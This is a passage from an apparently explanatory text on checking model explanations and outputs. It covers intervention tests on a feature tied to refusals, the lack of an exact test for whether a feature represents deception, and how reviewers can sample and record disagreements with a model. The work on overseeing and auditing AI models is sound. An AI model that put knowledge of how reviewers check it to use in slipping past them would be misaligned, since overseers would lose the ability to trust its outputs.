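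The result is harder to interpret than a proof. If nothing changes, the feature may have no role in refusals, or other features may carry the same information. If refusals fall, the feature may also have other effects that nobody measured. Schut and colleagues note that establishing a causal link between a concept and a model's predictions is still a subject of research. Another test, suggested by their filter, is whether learning the concept makes a different program better at some task. This measures whether the concept is useful without asking anyone if it looks meaningful.

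Most features and outputs have no check of this kind. A proof checker needs a claim stated exactly enough for a computer to verify, and nobody has stated "this answer is honest" or "this feature represents deception" that exactly. Outcomes may come too late or have several possible causes. A reviewer's own decision can also prevent them. If a reviewer refuses to run a command, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. Interventions can test an explanation only if it makes a definite prediction about behaviour, which a vague explanation doesn't. Even a correct prediction may fit several explanations equally well.

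If a reliable check takes too many resources to run on every disagreement, a team can run it on a random sample. If the model is right in 60 of 100 sampled disagreements, it is probably right in 50% to 70% of similar ones. If there is no reliable check, the team can still find out which targets its reviewers overlooked or dismissed. It should record the remaining disagreements as unresolved, because counting them all as the model's errors would hide any target that only the model can detect.
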